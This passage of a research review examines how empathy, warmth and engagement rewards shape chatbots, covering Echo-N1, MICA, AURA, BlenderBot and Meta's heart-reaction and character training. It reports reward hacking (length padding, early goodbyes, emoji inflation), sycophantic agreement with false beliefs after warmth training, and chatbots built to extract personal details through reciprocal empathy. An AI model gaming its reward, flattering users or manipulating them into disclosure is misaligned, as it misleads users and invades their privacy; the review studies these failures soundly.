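MIME, which Sharma and colleagues had not trained on the empathy score, shows that generic sympathy can do well on it even without optimisation. MIME's replies hardly varied, and one told a person afraid of losing their only two best friends "That is a good thing to do". Even so, its gain in empathy score was larger than PARTNER's before reinforcement learning.

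Removing mutual information from PARTNER's reward did not cause the same collapse. If anything, PARTNER's suggestions became very slightly more varied, so the experiment doesn't show that this part of the reward kept them specific. Reinforcement learning reduced variety by about 10%, but this could partly reflect longer replies, which tend to reuse more word pairs.

Human judges partly supported the empathy gain. For both empathy and specificity, six graduate students in clinical psychology preferred PARTNER's suggestions to those of every existing system. For empathy, they preferred the full system to the versions without coherence or mutual information about 55% of the time. They preferred human experts' rewritings to PARTNER's 80% to 90% of the time, so the score still missed much of what made a rewriting better.

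### Judging empathy during training

More recently, *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of reward model in training a companion chatbot. The researchers started from Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. They used the same preference data to fine-tune a scalar reward model, which gives each reply a number, and a generative one, which writes out reasoning about the user's personality and needs before choosing which of two replies suits that user better.

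With the scalar reward model, the chatbot's replies grew within a few training steps until they hit the maximum length. The preferred replies in the data were usually longer than the rejected ones, and the reward model had learned to favour length regardless of content. With the generative reward model, the reward rose steadily and replies did not reach the maximum length. However, this run also used a second reward model that scored whether replies sounded human, which may have contributed to the difference.

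Zhang and colleagues also varied how the scalar model computed its reward. The gaming began after about 3,000 training samples when the model scored each reply on its own, and after about 4,000 when it estimated the probability that the reply was better than a fixed reference answer. Replacing that probability with a binary reward, which is 1 if the reply is judged better than the reference and 0 otherwise, also delayed the gaming.

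An example suggests why a binary reward delays gaming without preventing it. If padding raises a reply's estimated chance of beating the reference from 70% to 90%, the continuous reward rises by 0.2 and the binary reward doesn't change. But if padding raises the chance from 40% to 60%, the binary reward rises from 0 to 1, which encourages padding more strongly than the continuous reward's rise of 0.2.

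Accuracy tests did not predict which reward model would fail. The same was true of two judges that the team trained to tell human replies from machine-written ones, one using only the reply and the other using the conversation as well.

| Reward model | Standard test | Harder test | Result in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy, scalar | 98.0% | 78.3% | Replies grew to the length limit |
| Empathy, generative | 93.3% | 69.0% | Reward rose steadily |
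| Human-likeness, reply only | 90.8% | 90.6% | Natural-sounding replies that ignored logic |
| Human-likeness, with conversation | 89.5% | 31.3% | Better balance of naturalness and coherence |

The harder test for empathy used replies from a different model, and the harder test for human-likeness used machine-written replies that an earlier judge had mistaken for human. In both pairs, training exploited the more accurate model. Part of the gap for empathy comes from stricter scoring, since the generative model had to choose correctly with the two replies in both orders. All the tests used an audit distribution, a fixed set of replies on which developers check a metric, but a policy in training soon produces replies unlike those in the set.

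*Echo-N1* used a reward intended for empathy, which led to longer replies. The team tracked length and reward but did not count emotional words, so the paper is evidence about length more than about emotional language.

### Rewards that improved emotional support

Training on empathy rewards can also help. The finished Echo-N1 model met the criteria for successful support in 14 of 30 simulated conversations, while the model it started from met them in none. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro judged progress in these conversations and had also generated the graded replies used to train the empathy reward model, so some of the improvement may reflect what Gemini rates as empathetic rather than what people would find supportive.

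Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, describe a reward that doesn't simply pay for more empathy. It comes from the same company, NatureSelect, and treats a simulated user as having three needs: cognitive, affective and proactive empathy. Roughly, these are needs for understanding, comfort and encouragement to act. The unmet needs are the coordinates x, y and z of a point, and zero on all three means the user has had enough support. A language model judges how each reply changes the coordinates, and the reward is the resulting fall in distance from zero:

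Distance = √(x² + y² + z²)

Reward = distance before the reply − distance after it

Suppose a user starts at (−6, −8, 0), a distance of 10. A comforting reply that raises the second coordinate by 2 reduces the distance to 8.49 and earns a reward of 1.51. If the user no longer needs comfort and is at (−6, 0, 0), the same reply moves them to (−6, 2, 0). The distance rises from 6 to 6.32, and the reward is −0.32. By this formula, comfort beyond what the user needs lowers the chatbot's reward, much as Grice's helper would be wrong to hand over six screws instead of four.

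The formula also limits the reward a chatbot can gain by prolonging a conversation. Without discounting, the rewards for all the replies add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, so the total can't exceed the starting distance. A policy could still exploit the judge, which could score emotional words as real progress.

*MICA* trained models by combining the reward for each reply with the rewards that followed it, so a question could get credit for progress several turns later. This raised Qwen3-32B's score on EMPA, a test of long supportive conversations, from 68.9 to 84.2. Ordinary GRPO, which gives a whole conversation one reward, reached 73.6. Three smaller models also improved.

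The gains were much smaller on tests unlike the training environment. Qwen3-32B rose from 74.0 to 75.7 on EQ-Bench and from 56.5% to 58.2% on EmoBench, two tests of emotional understanding. The training environment was adapted from EMPA, so the model had been trained with the same kind of simulated user and scoring scheme. The other two tests are therefore a better guide to how much it had learned about emotions in general, although this doesn't invalidate its improvement on EMPA. None of these results involved people seeking support.

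### Training for a warmer style

A warm style may have drawbacks even when no reward encourages it. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had chatbot replies from real conversations rewritten in a warmer style, with more empathy, validation and informal language but the same intended content. They trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. A measure of how much the text resembled speech between friends rather than strangers rose sharply over the first two passes through the data. Human raters also found the new replies warmer.

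The researchers tested each model before and after this training on 500 general-knowledge questions, 500 questions that invite common misconceptions, 500 medical questions and 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%.

| Questions | Increase in error rate after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
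| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Disinformation | 5.4 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 |

The average increase was 7.4 points in a regression that adjusted for differences between models and tasks, though the paper's summary gives a range of 10 to 30 points. The gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. For example, when a user wrote that they felt down and thought the Earth was flat, a warm model expressed sympathy and agreed.

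Several controls suggest that warmth caused the errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except for an 8.6-point drop for Llama-8b on one test, so training had not simply damaged their abilities. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates. When the team trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style, changes in their error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The cold replies may have differed from the warm ones in other ways too, but training on rewritten replies was clearly not enough to cause the errors.

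Reply length doesn't explain much of the increase in errors either. Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and longer replies had slightly fewer errors, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

In a preprint of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) prompted two of the models to be warm instead of training them. This also raised errors, but by less than training did and less consistently across tasks. When users stated false beliefs, errors rose by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and up to 12 for Llama-70b.

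These experiments measure how much accuracy models lose when trained to sound warm, not whether training inflates a warmth score. The models learned by copying examples and got no reward for sounding warmer than those examples, so the study can't show whether a model rewarded for warmth would keep adding emotional words. It does show that rewarding warmth could make a model less accurate well before its replies became absurd, and that standard knowledge tests might not reveal the loss.

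### Comparison with the evidence on length

Training plausibly inflates the use of emotional words, but the evidence is much weaker than for response length. Researchers have measured responses getting longer under PPO, DPO and GRPO, and in a commercial search system that was retrained every week. For emotional words, the best-documented example is a model that labels videos, and the clearest conversational example is a single sentence about a therapy chatbot. Neither example includes a count of emotional words before and after training.

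Singhal and colleagues tested a reward based only on length, which showed how much of the improvement such a reward could reproduce. None of the experiments in this section rewarded a conversational model simply for the number or share of emotional words. Their empathy rewards came from classifiers and judges that respond to more than vocabulary, so a higher score could reflect better support, more emotional words or both.

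Emotional words may be harder to inflate than length. A share of emotional words can't exceed 1, PARTNER's scale gives only 2 of its 6 points for expressing emotion, and the penalties in *AffectGPT-RL* stopped the surplus words with few drawbacks. But inflation could also be easier to miss, because most training software records reply length automatically, while a developer who wants to track emotional vocabulary has to choose a dictionary or classifier first. Preference training might steadily push models towards more emotional words, since people voting between replies tend to favour a positive tone.

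Monitoring response length would not necessarily reveal an increase in mistakes. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, the warm models made more mistakes while writing replies that were 16% shorter.

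## A simulated-user experiment: a survey chatbot rewarded for long, personal and emotional answers

AURA, a survey chatbot, is rewarded for what people write back, whereas most of the training experiments on length and empathy rewarded a model for its own words. Jinwen Tang and Yi Shang of the University of Missouri designed it for campus surveys, which ask students and staff about their experience of matters such as teaching, money and discrimination. The paper *AURA* and Tang's dissertation, *New AI-Driven Tools for Enhancing Campus Well-being*, give its scoring formula, learning rule and test results, so readers can trace one metric from its formula to the questions the chatbot asks.

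### The score

Tang and Shang based the score on 467 replies that people had given to an earlier chatbot, TigerGPT, in 96 conversations. The median reply had ten words. Each reply gets four marks between 0 and 1, which combine as

Q = 0.20 × length + 0.20 × self-disclosure + 0.35 × emotion + 0.25 × specificity

- Length is the word count divided by 29, up to a maximum of 1.
- Self-disclosure is the number of first-person pronouns, including "we" and "our", divided by 3, up to a maximum of 1.
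- Emotion is the strength of the reply's VADER score, whether positive or negative.
- Specificity is the share of three kinds of detail that the reply contains: who or what, when, and where. GPT-4o judges whether each is present.

The score stops counting at 29 words and three pronouns, the 75th percentiles of the TigerGPT replies. Unlike a raw word count, it doesn't reward padding beyond those caps. But a reply can still earn most of the marks without containing anything specific.

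Suppose the chatbot asks two students about campus life. One writes, "I love it all, and everything about the experience has been great for me, because it is nice and things in general just turn out the way I expected." The other writes, "On Tuesdays the chemistry building's elevator is out of order."

| | Vague reply | Specific reply |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 29 words: 0.200 | 10 words: 0.069 |
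| Self-disclosure | 3 pronouns: 0.200 | No pronouns: 0 |
| Emotion | VADER strength 0.90: 0.315 | VADER strength 0: 0 |
| Specificity | No details: 0 | All three details: 0.250 |
| Q | 0.715 | 0.319 |

The university can act on the reply about the elevator, but the vague reply scores more than twice as much. Much of the difference comes from a few emotional words. Adding "love" to an otherwise neutral reply gives it a VADER strength of 0.64, which adds 0.22 to the score. Each kind of detail adds 0.083, so "love" adds more than two of the three kinds combined. A factual report of 29 words with all three kinds of detail, but no pronouns or emotional words, scores 0.45.

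In the TigerGPT replies, length correlated at 0.86 with self-disclosure and 0.66 with emotion, but at only 0.29 with specificity. Length, self-disclosure and emotion tend to rise together, and they carry 75% of the reward's weight. Tang and Shang recognised the overlap and gave length and self-disclosure lower weights to limit it. They also say that they counted pronouns, instead of dividing by the number of words, to avoid a mechanical dependence on length. But a raw count creates that dependence, and the 0.86 correlation was calculated with the capped raw count.

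Of the 467 replies, 414 (88.7%) had no specific details, 47 had one of the three kinds, five had two and one had all three. Specificity has a quarter of the weight in the score, but it supplied only about 0.011 of the average of 0.328, or roughly 3%. AURA classes a score of 0.6 or more as high, and 78 replies reached that level. At least 25 of those had no specific details, because only 53 replies in the whole collection had any.

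Tang and Shang gave emotion the largest weight because they consider it central to engagement and because it varied widely between replies. They gave specificity a moderate weight because it was so often zero. As evidence that the finished score worked, they point out that it spread the replies across the whole range from 0 to 1, but randomly assigned scores would do the same. They report no comparison with human ratings of how useful the replies were.

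### The learning loop

AURA chooses its next message from five types:

- Specification asks for a concrete example.
- Elaboration asks for more about the same subject.
- A topic probe moves to a related subject.
- Validation thanks the person or acknowledges what they said, without asking anything.
- Continuation asks whether there is anything to add.

AURA chooses the type of message based on the person's last reply, and a language model, GPT-4o-mini, then writes it. AURA puts each reply into one of five states according to its score. Scores below 0.3 are low, those from 0.3 to just under 0.6 are medium, and those of 0.6 or more are high. AURA also splits the low and high levels in two, by whether the score rose by more than 0.05 from the previous reply.

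Five types and five states make 25 combinations, and AURA keeps an estimated value for each. For 70% of its messages, it picks the type with the highest value in the current state. For the other 30%, it picks a type at random, in case a neglected one works better. The reward r is the change in Q from one reply to the next, and AURA uses it to update the value of the type it has just tried:

New value = old value + 0.3 × (r − old value)

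In the medium state, for example, elaboration starts with a value of 0.073 and specification with 0.071. If AURA asks someone to elaborate and their score falls by 0.10, elaboration's value drops to 0.021, and specification becomes the preferred choice in that state. AURA discards everything it has learned when the conversation ends. A conversation of 15 exchanges gives at most 14 rewards, so at least 11 of the 25 combinations go untested.

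The starting values therefore matter a great deal. They come from the TigerGPT conversations, by this formula:

Starting value = share of cases in which Q rose × average rise in those cases

After a low score that had not improved, a topic probe raised the score in 16 of 20 cases, by an average of 0.38, which gives a starting value of 0.305. The other four cases count as zero, however far the score fell. A question type that raised the score by 0.2 half the time and lowered it by 0.3 the other half would start at +0.10, although its average effect is −0.05. The formula therefore favours question types with erratic results. It also never gives a negative value, so the eight combinations with no data start at the lowest possible value, zero. *AURA* describes this zero as a neutral expectation.

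The next table compares the preferred type in each state with specification. The number of earlier cases behind each value is in brackets.

| State of the last reply | Type with the highest starting value | Starting value of specification |
|---|---|---|
| Low, improving | Specification, 0.058 (15) | 0.058 (15) |
| Low, not improving | Continuation, 0.476 (1) | 0.288 (112) |
| Medium | Elaboration, 0.073 (28) | 0.071 (66) |
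| High, improving | Elaboration, 0.020 (14) | 0.004 (33) |
| High, not improving | Elaboration, 0.083 (1) | 0.040 (9) |

Before AURA has spoken to anyone, specification is the preferred type in only one of five states. In the medium state, it is 0.002 behind the preferred type. Two of the other preferences are based on a single earlier case.

### Results with simulated students

Tang and Shang tested AURA on students simulated by GPT-4o-mini, the same model that wrote AURA's questions. The four students were a biology senior, a psychology junior, a computer science sophomore and an English senior. Each had five conversations of 15 exchanges with each version of the chatbot, making 20 conversations per version. The baseline version chose its question types at random in roughly the proportions that TigerGPT had used. Three versions of AURA differed in how often they chose a question type at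 random.

| Version | First score | Last score | Change | Change compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.471 | 0.465 | −0.006 | |
| AURA, 15% random | 0.451 | 0.538 | +0.087 | +0.093 (p = 0.078) |
| AURA, 30% random | 0.512 | 0.582 | +0.070 | +0.076 (p = 0.044) |
| AURA, random share falling from 40% to 5% | 0.483 | 0.517 | +0.034 | +0.040 (p = 0.345) |

Only the recommended version, with 30% random choices, had a gain that passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05. But making three comparisons raises the probability that at least one will pass by chance. A standard correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, would require p < 0.017. The test also treats the 20 conversations as independent, although they came from only four characters.

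Both documents sometimes give the gain as 0.12, the difference between the final scores of 0.582 and 0.465. About a third of that difference was already present in the first replies, before AURA had any reward to learn from. The 0.076 figure adjusts for the different starting points.

AURA also asked very different questions from the baseline.

| Type | Baseline | AURA, 30% random |
|---|---|---|
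| Specification | 58.5% | 22.2% |
| Elaboration | 27.4% | 48.1% |
| Topic probe | 12.9% | 13.0% |
| Validation | 0.8% | 7.9% |
| Continuation | 0.4% | 8.8% |

### Two explanations for the change in questions

Tang and Shang think AURA learned to interview better. In their view, TigerGPT asked for concrete examples so often that it risked tiring people, and it gave too few of the acknowledgements that build rapport. AURA corrected both faults, and the simulated students responded with better answers.

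Some evidence from real people supports this. TigerGPT used specification for 62.3% of its questions, yet 88.7% of the replies had no specific detail, so more such questions would probably not have helped. The web survey by Barari and colleagues shows that a single follow-up, usually a request to elaborate, can make answers more specific. *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging* (2024) reviews work in which a chatbot that used active listening got better answers from people, by measures based on Grice's maxims, than one that gave generic responses.

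Goodhart's law suggests a less favourable explanation, which is that AURA may have dropped requests for specifics because specific details seldom raise the score. If one request in five drew out one kind of detail, each request would add an average of 0.017 to the score through specificity, while a question that got the person to write "love" once would add 0.22. A policy that follows the score would learn to ask whatever draws long, personal and emotional replies, and the survey would collect fewer facts.

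The change in questions is weak evidence for either explanation, because much of it follows from the starting values and the random choices. AURA's simulated conversations had an average score of 0.553, so many replies were probably medium or high, and in those states elaboration starts with the highest value. Tang and Shang accept that the starting values probably caused the rise in elaboration. They attribute the fall in specification to discovery, but the same values would produce that too. Always picking the question type with the highest value turns a lead of 0.002 into a strong preference.

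Random choice accounts for most of the rise in validation. A chatbot that chooses at random from five message types 30% of the time will use each type in 6% of its messages, even a type it would not otherwise choose.

| Version of AURA | Share expected from random choice alone | Actual share of validation |
|---|---|---|
| 15% random | 3% | 2.9% |
| Falling from 40% to 5% | About 4% | 3.8% |
| 30% random | 6% | 7.9% |

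In two of the versions, validation was slightly less common than expected by chance. In the recommended version, it exceeded 6% by only about six messages out of roughly 300. These figures give little support for *AURA*'s claim that the tenfold increase is a sign the system discovered the value of validation.

The labels also exaggerate the contrast with TigerGPT. About 65% of TigerGPT's questions had more than one purpose, and the analysis counted only the main one. A message that thanked someone and then asked for an example could count as specification, so TigerGPT may have acknowledged people far more often than 0.9% of the time. *AURA*'s example of specification is a question about how satisfied a student is with their academic programme and why, which doesn't call for a name, time or place.

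### Why the results can't decide between them

The experiment measured success as the last score minus the first. AURA's reward was the change in that score at each exchange, and these changes add up to the same difference. The experiment therefore tested whether AURA could raise the score it was rewarded for raising, which it could do under either explanation.

Neither document gives separate results for the four parts of the score. A gain of 0.076 could come from specificity rising by 0.30, which is nearly one more kind of detail in every reply. It could also come from emotion rising by 0.25 while specificity fell by 0.046, a loss of one detail in about every seven replies. The published figures therefore don't show that AURA increases the specificity and depth of replies, as the dissertation's abstract claims. Elsewhere, the dissertation describes its score as a proxy that may encode stylistic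 biases.

Using simulated students is another problem, especially for an explanation based on fatigue. Real people's conversations with TigerGPT had a median of 2.5 exchanges, and 29% ended after one, whereas the simulated students stayed for all 15. The simulated students also gave higher-scoring replies, averaging 0.513 with the baseline chatbot, compared with 0.328 for real people talking to TigerGPT. That difference of 0.185 is more than twice the gain from AURA, although the longer conversations and differently worded questions may explain part of it. The character descriptions also mattered, as the psychology student was meant to be highly expressive emotionally and the English student was meant to give elaborate answers.

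Studies in other settings have found similar differences between simulated users and people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks that involved help from an AI agent. The simulators were too cooperative, wrote in too uniform a style and lacked realistic frustration, which made the agents look more successful than they were with people. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites several earlier studies with similar findings. *MirrorBench* (2026) lists verbosity among the common failures of simulated users, which is a problem when length is part of the score.

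The choice of simulator can also change the result. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that an agent's success rate on retail customer-service tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. They also found that simulation underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones, so a developer can't correct for the error by subtracting a fixed amount. AURA's test used a single simulator. Tang and Shang acknowledge that studies with real people are still necessary, and chose simulation because it let them test every version of the chatbot with the same characters.

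The easiest useful check would be to publish each version's specificity marks, which AURA already computes for every reply. The rapport explanation would look much better if specificity held steady or rose while requests for specifics fell, and the Goodhart explanation would look much better if specificity fell while emotion and pronouns rose. Testing a version that kept the starting values fixed would show how much of the gain came from learning during the conversation.

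A convincing answer would need a randomised trial with real students. Raters who didn't know which chatbot had asked the questions would score the replies for relevance and specificity, as Xiao and colleagues' coders did for game trailers. The trial would also need to record how many students gave up early, because a chatbot that tires people could otherwise look good if only the remaining students' replies were scored.

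### Chatbots that draw out self-disclosure

AURA treats self-disclosure as one sign of a good reply. Other experiments have tried to increase it directly, often by having the chatbot disclose something first. The idea comes from human conversation, where people tend to respond to a personal disclosure with one of their own. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) summarises experiments since 2000 in which people also did this with computers. The benefits depended on whether the disclosure was relevant and seemed appropriate.

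In *Dialoging Resonance* (2021), people told a recommendation chatbot more about themselves as its own disclosures became deeper. The effect was clearer in conversations about COVID-19 than about films, possibly because someone worried about illness has more reason to share personal things than someone looking for a film.

*From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026) found a different result with a robot that worked with people on a task. People disclosed less to a robot that revealed a lot about itself than to one that revealed little. Prompting people to disclose had a much larger effect, making the odds of a higher disclosure rating about five times as great. It also increased disclosure more for the more revealing robot, and on the usual reading of the coefficients, the two robots drew almost equal disclosure when they prompted people. A chatbot rewarded for disclosure might therefore learn to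 keep asking personal questions instead of building rapport.

More self-disclosure can be useful, and an outside measure can test whether it is. In *Self-Disclosing Chatbot*, Park, Park and Seo describe a chatbot that tells students about its own worries before asking about theirs. They compared stress assessments from the conversations with a standard stress questionnaire. Agreement to within one point was 0.94 for this chatbot and 0.86 for one that asked the same questions without disclosing anything. Students also named the causes of their stress more concretely. This is better evidence than a rise in pronoun use, because agreement with the questionnaire would not improve just because students talked about themselves more.

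When disclosure is the goal, people lose privacy. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to chatbots that used one of four approaches. Ordinary chatbots had no instruction to collect personal information. Direct ones asked for it openly, and helpful ones answered the person's request before asking. Reciprocal ones also offered empathy, validation and relatable stories. The team used software to count the personal details in each conversation and checked some of them against the recruitment service's records of the participants.

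| Approach | Personal details collected | Participants with verified false details |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Fewest | 3 |
| Reciprocal | More | 4 |
| Direct | Most | 16 |
| Helpful | About as many as direct | 17 |

The last column covers only the 40 people in a sample whose false answers the team could confirm. One person gave a name but said it was fictitious for safety reasons. Others gave an age range or named a continent instead of a country. People often objected to the direct and helpful chatbots' questions as too personal, and one said it felt like an interrogation. Nobody reported discomfort with the reciprocal chatbot, although a few found its stories inauthentic. People trusted it about as much as the ordinary chatbot.

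All three information-seeking chatbots were far more effective than a form at getting people to share personal details. When the team used a form to ask for these details in exchange for a more personalised chat, 24% of people provided any. More than 90% did so in conversation with these chatbots, and their answers were richer. Some people also revealed details about friends or relatives, who had not agreed to take part.

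Zhan and colleagues instructed their chatbots to collect information and did not train them on a disclosure score. But their results show that a score based on the number of details would favour the direct or helpful approach, which people disliked and often answered falsely. Excluding false details from the score would make the reciprocal approach more attractive, because people felt less need to protect themselves and answered it truthfully more often. A more accurate disclosure metric could therefore increase the harm to privacy.

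AURA's pronoun count is a crude measure of disclosure, and its designers want to help respondents, but the survey could still collect sensitive material. The dissertation proposes that when respondents raise concerns, separate models could screen for signs of depression and other distress. It recommends encryption, limited data collection and a clear choice to opt in. These safeguards don't affect which question AURA asks next, and AURA's score has no equivalent of Han and colleagues' penalty for intruding on privacy.

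## Evidence from deployed chatbots and their users

Tang and Shang tested AURA only on simulated students. Companies that run public chatbots can observe real users, and they have commercial reasons to keep them talking. Several have tuned their systems on the length of users' replies, emoji reactions or return visits, and have published some of the results.

### Early engagement rewards

Developers of social chatbots treated longer conversations as a goal well before ChatGPT. Microsoft judged its companion chatbot XiaoIce by the average number of turns in a session. Natasha Jaques and colleagues trained dialogue models on recorded conversations, with rewards based on how people had responded. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers of the companion app Chai optimised for engagement, which they estimated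 partly from how often users asked for a different reply.

In *Deep RL with Hierarchical Action Exploration for Dialogue Generation*, Cho, Takahashi and colleagues (2023) rewarded features of the chatbot's own replies. They call reply length a critical signal of engagement, citing XiaoIce's designers. They trained four small models on a fixed collection of everyday dialogues, with rewards for long replies, surprise, questions and avoiding dull stock phrases. In one model, T5, the average reply grew from 9.7 to 14.8 tokens, and the share of replies with a word such as "Wow" or "Amazing" rose from 6% to 20%.

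Ten people who chatted with the models rated all four as more informative after this training. On a scale from 0 to 2, T5's rating rose from 0.9 to 1.4. The longer replies and the surprise may not explain this increase, because generic replies scored 0 and one of the rewards discouraged them. T5's empathy rating rose even more, from 0.5 to 1.4, but a model could score 0 for empathy just for giving mostly short replies.

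### Selecting for the user's next reply

Pang and colleagues used 3.1 million messages that BlenderBot, a public chatbot from Meta, sent between August 2022 and January 2023, and people's replies to them. They labelled each BlenderBot message as good or bad using a simple test, such as whether the person replied at all, wrote at least 20 words or sounded joyful. For each test, they trained a classifier to predict the label from the conversation up to that point. They then had BlenderBot generate 20 candidate replies and used the classifier to pick the one with the highest predicted chance of passing.

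Five crowdworkers compared each selected reply with BlenderBot's ordinary one and chose the more "sensible, engaging, and friendly". The lead in the table is the percentage of comparisons that the selected reply won minus the percentage it lost. GPT-3.5 judged the behaviours in the other columns, and its judgements matched the researchers' more than 90% of the time.

| Replies selected for | Lead over ordinary replies | Seeks information | Controversial | Unfriendly |
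|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary BlenderBot) | | 32.5% | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| High probability under BlenderBot | +3.0 | 43.0% | 16.0% | 7.0% |
| Any answer from the user | −1.0 | 47.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| An answer of 5 words or more | +5.0 | 56.0% | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| An answer of 20 words or more | +12.0 | 46.0% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| A positive answer of 5 words or more | +6.5 | 41.0% | 9.5% | 6.0% |
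| A joyful answer of 5 words or more | +9.5 | 49.0% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Selecting chatbot replies for long user answers produced the most popular replies, but more of them were unfriendly. Pang and colleagues suggest that a chatbot can get a response by provoking people, and they note that a long answer may be a tirade against what the chatbot just said. Selecting for any answer, regardless of length, produced the most controversial replies and no gain in preference. Selecting for joy was nearly as popular as selecting for long answers and halved the share of controversial replies.

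Each behaviour figure comes from 200 replies, so some of these differences are uncertain. The rise in unfriendly replies from 18 to 25 could easily be due to chance. The rise in controversial ones from 34 to 49 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance on a simple test. The drop from 34 to 17 when selecting for joy is much less likely to be due to chance.

Pang and colleagues warn that less controversy isn't always an improvement. A chatbot that steers towards cheerful answers may avoid serious subjects, such as social injustice or something bad that happened to the user that day. Their crowdworkers would probably not have penalised this, since the instructions asked for friendly replies and didn't mention informativeness.

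The chatbot's replies hardly got longer. They averaged 19.7 words or tokens without selection, 21.9 when selected to elicit user answers of 20 words or more, and 19.4 when selected to elicit joy. Asking questions seems to have been a more important way of getting users to talk. Some of those questions were irrelevant. The share of replies that asked for information but were off topic rose from 3% to 8% when the target was a user answer of at least five words.

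Best-of-20 selection moves a policy about 2 nats from its starting point, a small shift compared with most training. The study also didn't test the new selection method with users, so it's unknown whether they would have written more.

### Optimising for heart reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta, working on its Meta AI assistant, trained a model to predict whether a user would react to a message with a heart. About one message in 1,000 gets one. Meta chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week.

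Across ten models that had not been trained to get hearts, the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live use. The team then trained three versions of an assistant that differed only in how much weight the reward gave to predicted hearts, and randomly assigned each user to one version. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" | Change in reply length |
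|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0.72% | |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% | +1% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% | −2% |

The proxy and the hearts rose together, so they stayed linked during optimisation. But hearts predicted helpfulness less well than before, as scored by a separate reward model using annotators' preferences. Han, Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of helpfulness to competition between the objectives, because the more training focuses on hearts, the less it focuses on helpfulness.

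The assistant's goodbyes show how rewarding hearts can reinforce a coincidental pattern. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The assistant learned to say goodbye early. It answered one greeting with "It was nice chatting with you" and wished the person a wonderful day. At the highest weight on hearts, it sometimes said goodbye on every turn when the user's messages were unclear. Both versions trained on hearts also ended replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the version trained without them.

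These goodbyes are the paper's main example of reward hacking, but they can't explain much of the gain. If messages with "bye" were still twice as likely to get a heart, the extra goodbyes would account for only about 2 points of the 28% increase. A change in tone more likely caused the rest. The replies used more exclamation marks, a sentiment classifier rated them as more positive, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

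This is the closest thing to a controlled test of emotional-word inflation in a deployed assistant. Length stayed almost constant because the team had made sure beforehand that the heart predictor barely favoured long replies. They did no similar check for tone. But the paper doesn't report a count of emotional words, and some users may have wanted a more cheerful assistant.

The distortions also depend on which signal is optimised. Selecting BlenderBot messages likely to get a reply, or a long reply, made it ask more questions, while training Meta AI to earn heart reactions made it ask fewer. A developer who checked only whether conversations were getting longer would have missed the problem at Meta AI.

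### Engagement training at Meta

Meta put the model behind its user-created AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger through many more rounds of optimisation. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model, the last eight of which Meta released between August 2024 and April 2025. For each release, the team compared randomly chosen users of the new and old models over seven days. They measured engagement breadth, the average share of days (or other intervals) in the period on which people used the characters, and engagement depth, the average amount of use among people who used them at all.

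Seven of the eight releases raised engagement. The exception, version 12, had the best score from the reward model. On prompts from users, the reward model rated version 12's replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. But engagement breadth rose only 0.05% and engagement depth fell 2.9%. On prompts from Meta's internal testers, the figure was only 43.7%, a sign that the improvement didn't generalise.

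This drop in engagement matches the falling part of an overoptimisation curve, with engagement as the true reward. Nie and colleagues responded with a rule that the reward model should prefer a new version less than 65% of the time, and ideally about 60%. The next three releases raised engagement again. Three successes don't establish that 65% is the right limit, particularly since the team also changed its data and its instructions to annotators.

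One of those changes was meant to reduce emojis, which had become much more common in versions 11 and 12. The team thought heavy use looked formulaic and inauthentic. Emojis can't fully explain version 12's failure, because version 11 also used many and raised depth by 18.2%.

Emoji use was also hard to prevent. In a separate experiment, Nie and colleagues deleted all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so an emoji could no longer raise the score directly. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The researchers attribute this to the chatbot imitating earlier messages in the conversation. The reward model could also have favoured excited wording that tends to come with emojis, in which case deleting the emojis wouldn't have removed the incentive.

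Average reply length stayed between about 50 and 65 tokens over the 15 versions, while the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from roughly 45% to 60%. The team monitored both measures and filtered out preference pairs whose two replies differed too much in length or number of emojis.

The team also tried predicting thumbs-up reactions and whether people would continue the conversation, but decided not to train directly on either prediction because both were too easy to exploit. People seldom give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but may give one to the full answer that follows, so a reward based on thumbs-up favours a wordy answer over a useful question. People also tend to react at the end of a conversation, when flattery and good wishes are common.

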